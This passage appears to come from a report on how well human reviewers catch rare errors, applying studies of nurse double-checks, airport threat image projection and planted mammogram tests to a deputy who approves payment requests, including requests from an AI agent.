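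*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving medication in a children's hospital. Nurses carried out some form of check on nearly all of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. When required, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps they did so when something worried them, or perhaps the more careful nurses volunteered.

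Requiring two signatures doesn't ensure that both signers check the work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted drug errors, staff handled a median of six of the eight problems but carried out only one of the seven steps of the double-check.

In a randomised simulation reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double-checks.

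If two nurses each missed 33.7% of the errors and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 11% (0.337 × 0.337), and together they would catch 89%. The pairs caught well below 89%. Some errors are presumably hard for everyone, but there was also evidence that nurses relied on each other. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers.

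Only experienced nurses benefited, with their catch rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. The rate for less experienced nurses fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

Older research is also inconclusive. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses caught more simulated errors than single nurses but still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checking beats single-checking. An earlier comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double-checking and 2.98 without. Even if double-checking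 caused the whole difference, preventing one error would take more than 1,100 double-checks.

Although these studies concern giving out medication rather than approving invoices, they suggest how a company should use a second approver. The second approver should be experienced, decide before seeing the first approver's decision, and review only payments where a mistake would be expensive.

The two approvers could also look for different things. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. In accounts payable, the deputy could check whether the goods arrived while the controller confirms the supplier's bank account by telephone. Neither could then skip her own check on the assumption that the other had done it. But only one person would make each check, so both should still confirm the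 account for the most dangerous changes.

### Checking a sample afterwards

The controller can instead repeat a sample of the deputy's reviews, which takes less work. On the earlier figures, six of the 600 requests during the owner's leave are bad and the deputy misses 40% of bad requests, so she approves two or three. If the controller re-examines a random tenth of the queue, the sample has roughly a three in four chance of containing none of these bad approvals, so a clean sample is weak evidence that no fraud got through.

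Reviewing a sample of the deputy's decisions can reveal more common faults, such as approvals without a delivery note. The controller could also draw half the sample from new suppliers and unusually large invoices, where a bad approval is more likely. Doing this before Thursday's payment run would help, because the company can still withhold payment. To keep her review independent, she should make her own decision on each invoice before she sees the deputy's.

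### What airports have learned from planted tests

Airport security has an extreme version of the problem of rare bad cases, because a screener may never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. A message appears when the screener finds the image or fails to find it within a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). According to CASRA (2021), a Swiss organisation that researches security screening, planted images raise the share of bags with a visible threat to about 2–4%.

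Planted tests measure performance, but they might also improve it by making bad cases seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In an experiment with eye tracking, detection of the rare letters rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers added trials with known targets. The students looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the added trials, but they didn't inspect more of the screen.

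This kind of attention may not extend to errors that the tests leave out. In another experiment the students searched for two letters, and one group had planted trials with only one of them. Those trials did not improve detection of the other letter. A deputy whose tests all contain duplicate invoices may get better at finding duplicates but not forged bank details.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a less encouraging result. It compared two ways of dividing the same amount of work on simulated mammograms. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted ones, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people with planted images found more tumours but also raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Their ability to tell a tumour from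 harmless tissue was about the same. Most participants were students, but the result suggests that planted tests can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

For the owner's leave, the company could plant 20 bad requests among the 600. With the six real ones, about 4% of the requests would be bad, near the top of the airport range. The deputy would need an hour in total to review the planted requests. It is unknown whether so few tests would sharpen her attention, because the laboratory studies used far more, but they would still show which bad requests she catches.

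Somebody outside the approval queue, such as an internal auditor, should write the tests. The payment software must recognise them and refuse to pay even if the deputy approves, but her screen must not show which requests are tests. Any telephone number in a test letter should reach the auditor. The errors should also be beyond dispute, because a test on which sensible people disagree measures their tolerance for risk. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of different reviewers, and it labelled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one.

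### How to read the results

Suppose the deputy catches 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%. With so few tests, her true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

If the deputy caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the interval for the deputy's catch rate would run from about 48% to 85%. If the owner had caught 16 of 20, his interval would be 58% to 92%. These intervals overlap too much for the company to tell who is the better reviewer, but it could conclude that the deputy almost certainly misses more than one planted error in ten. With 200 tests and the same 70% catch rate, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%, but the company would have to collect results from several people or over a much longer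 period.

The average can also hide the most useful information. Her 14 catches might break down like this:

| Planted error | Tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong quantity | 6 | 5 |
| Altered account number | 6 | 1 |

The delegate is good at spotting the problems listed in the owner's handover note, but something is wrong with the way she checks accounts. She caught only one of six account tests, which is a small sample but enough reason to look at what her screen shows. It may show only the last four digits of the new account number and omit the old one.

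The company also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 20. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for a screener, who can flag or miss a dangerous bag and clear or flag a harmless one. If the deputy wrongly refuses 2% of the 594 good requests, 12 suppliers will have a reason to complain. At 20%, 119 would, and the same catch rate would be much less impressive.

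Approval rates and review times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The refusal rate may fall because the deputy has stopped reading or because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Reviews may get shorter because the deputy has become careless or more practised, and a long review may include time spent away from the task. Only extremes, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, can be interpreted without other evidence.

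Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that don't rise when requests become more complex. They also suggest checking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes are high. Such warning signs are reasonable grounds for planting a few more tests, but they are too ambiguous to justify a reprimand.

### Gaming and trust

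People can learn to recognise a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of such images to contain visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying in plain view on a small purse. The figure was 65% for images on loose items in a tray and 8% for images inside bags.

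The airport's average catch rate was 88%, but screeners may have caught some of the tests because they were clumsily made. A screener who looks for odd edges could score well and still miss a real weapon. The equivalent in accounts payable would be a test invoice that always arrives at ten on a Friday from a supplier nobody has heard of. The auditor should instead copy real invoices, change one detail in each, and spread the tests over the week.

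Rewards and penalties encourage other kinds of gaming. Under Goodhart's law, which Mitchell and colleagues mention, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the deputy's bonus depended on her catch rate, she would have a reason to refuse anything slightly unusual, and if it depended on short review times, she would approve faster. A combined target would be harder to game but would still leave out useful work such as writing the owner a helpful note.

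Staff may also resent being tested in secret. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring oversight is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. The company can tell everyone that planted requests exist, how it will use the results, and who will see them, without revealing which requests are tests. The tests can work even when people know about them. Chen and Howe's participants were told about the planted images and still found more tumours.

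Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their catch rate is too low. That would be too harsh for a deputy with 20 tests and a two-week grant. If she misses an altered account number, the auditor should first give the same request to several colleagues. If most of them miss it too, the screen or the workload is probably at fault. If only she misses it, the owner can show her how to check, and the controller can take over large payments until she has practised.

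### What careful review costs

Human review can cost more than the AI system it supervises. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70–75% of the agent's variable running costs, and AI model usage made up 20–25%. This is one case, reported second-hand by someone whose company has an interest in automation. If it is typical, managers who want to save money will look first at cutting human review.

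The earlier figures for accounts payable allow a rough comparison. At 40 euros an hour, a three-minute check costs 2 euros. If 1% of invoices are bad and the deputy catches 60% of those, checking a 4,000-euro invoice avoids an expected loss of 24 euros. For an invoice of about 330 euros, the check costs as much as it saves, which supports paying small matched invoices under a standing rule. These savings assume that the deputy examines the request; if she approves it without reading, the company still pays for part of her time and gets almost nothing for it.

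A second approver is worth her cost only if she prevents enough loss beyond what the first approver already prevents. Suppose she raises the catch rate by ten percentage points. On the 4,000-euro invoice, she reduces the expected loss by another 4 euros for 2 euros of work, a small gain that a delayed payment could easily cancel. On a change of bank details with a 2% chance of fraud and 400,000 euros at stake, she reduces the expected loss by 800 euros. Her time costs less than 7 euros, even if she spends ten minutes on the check and telephones the supplier.
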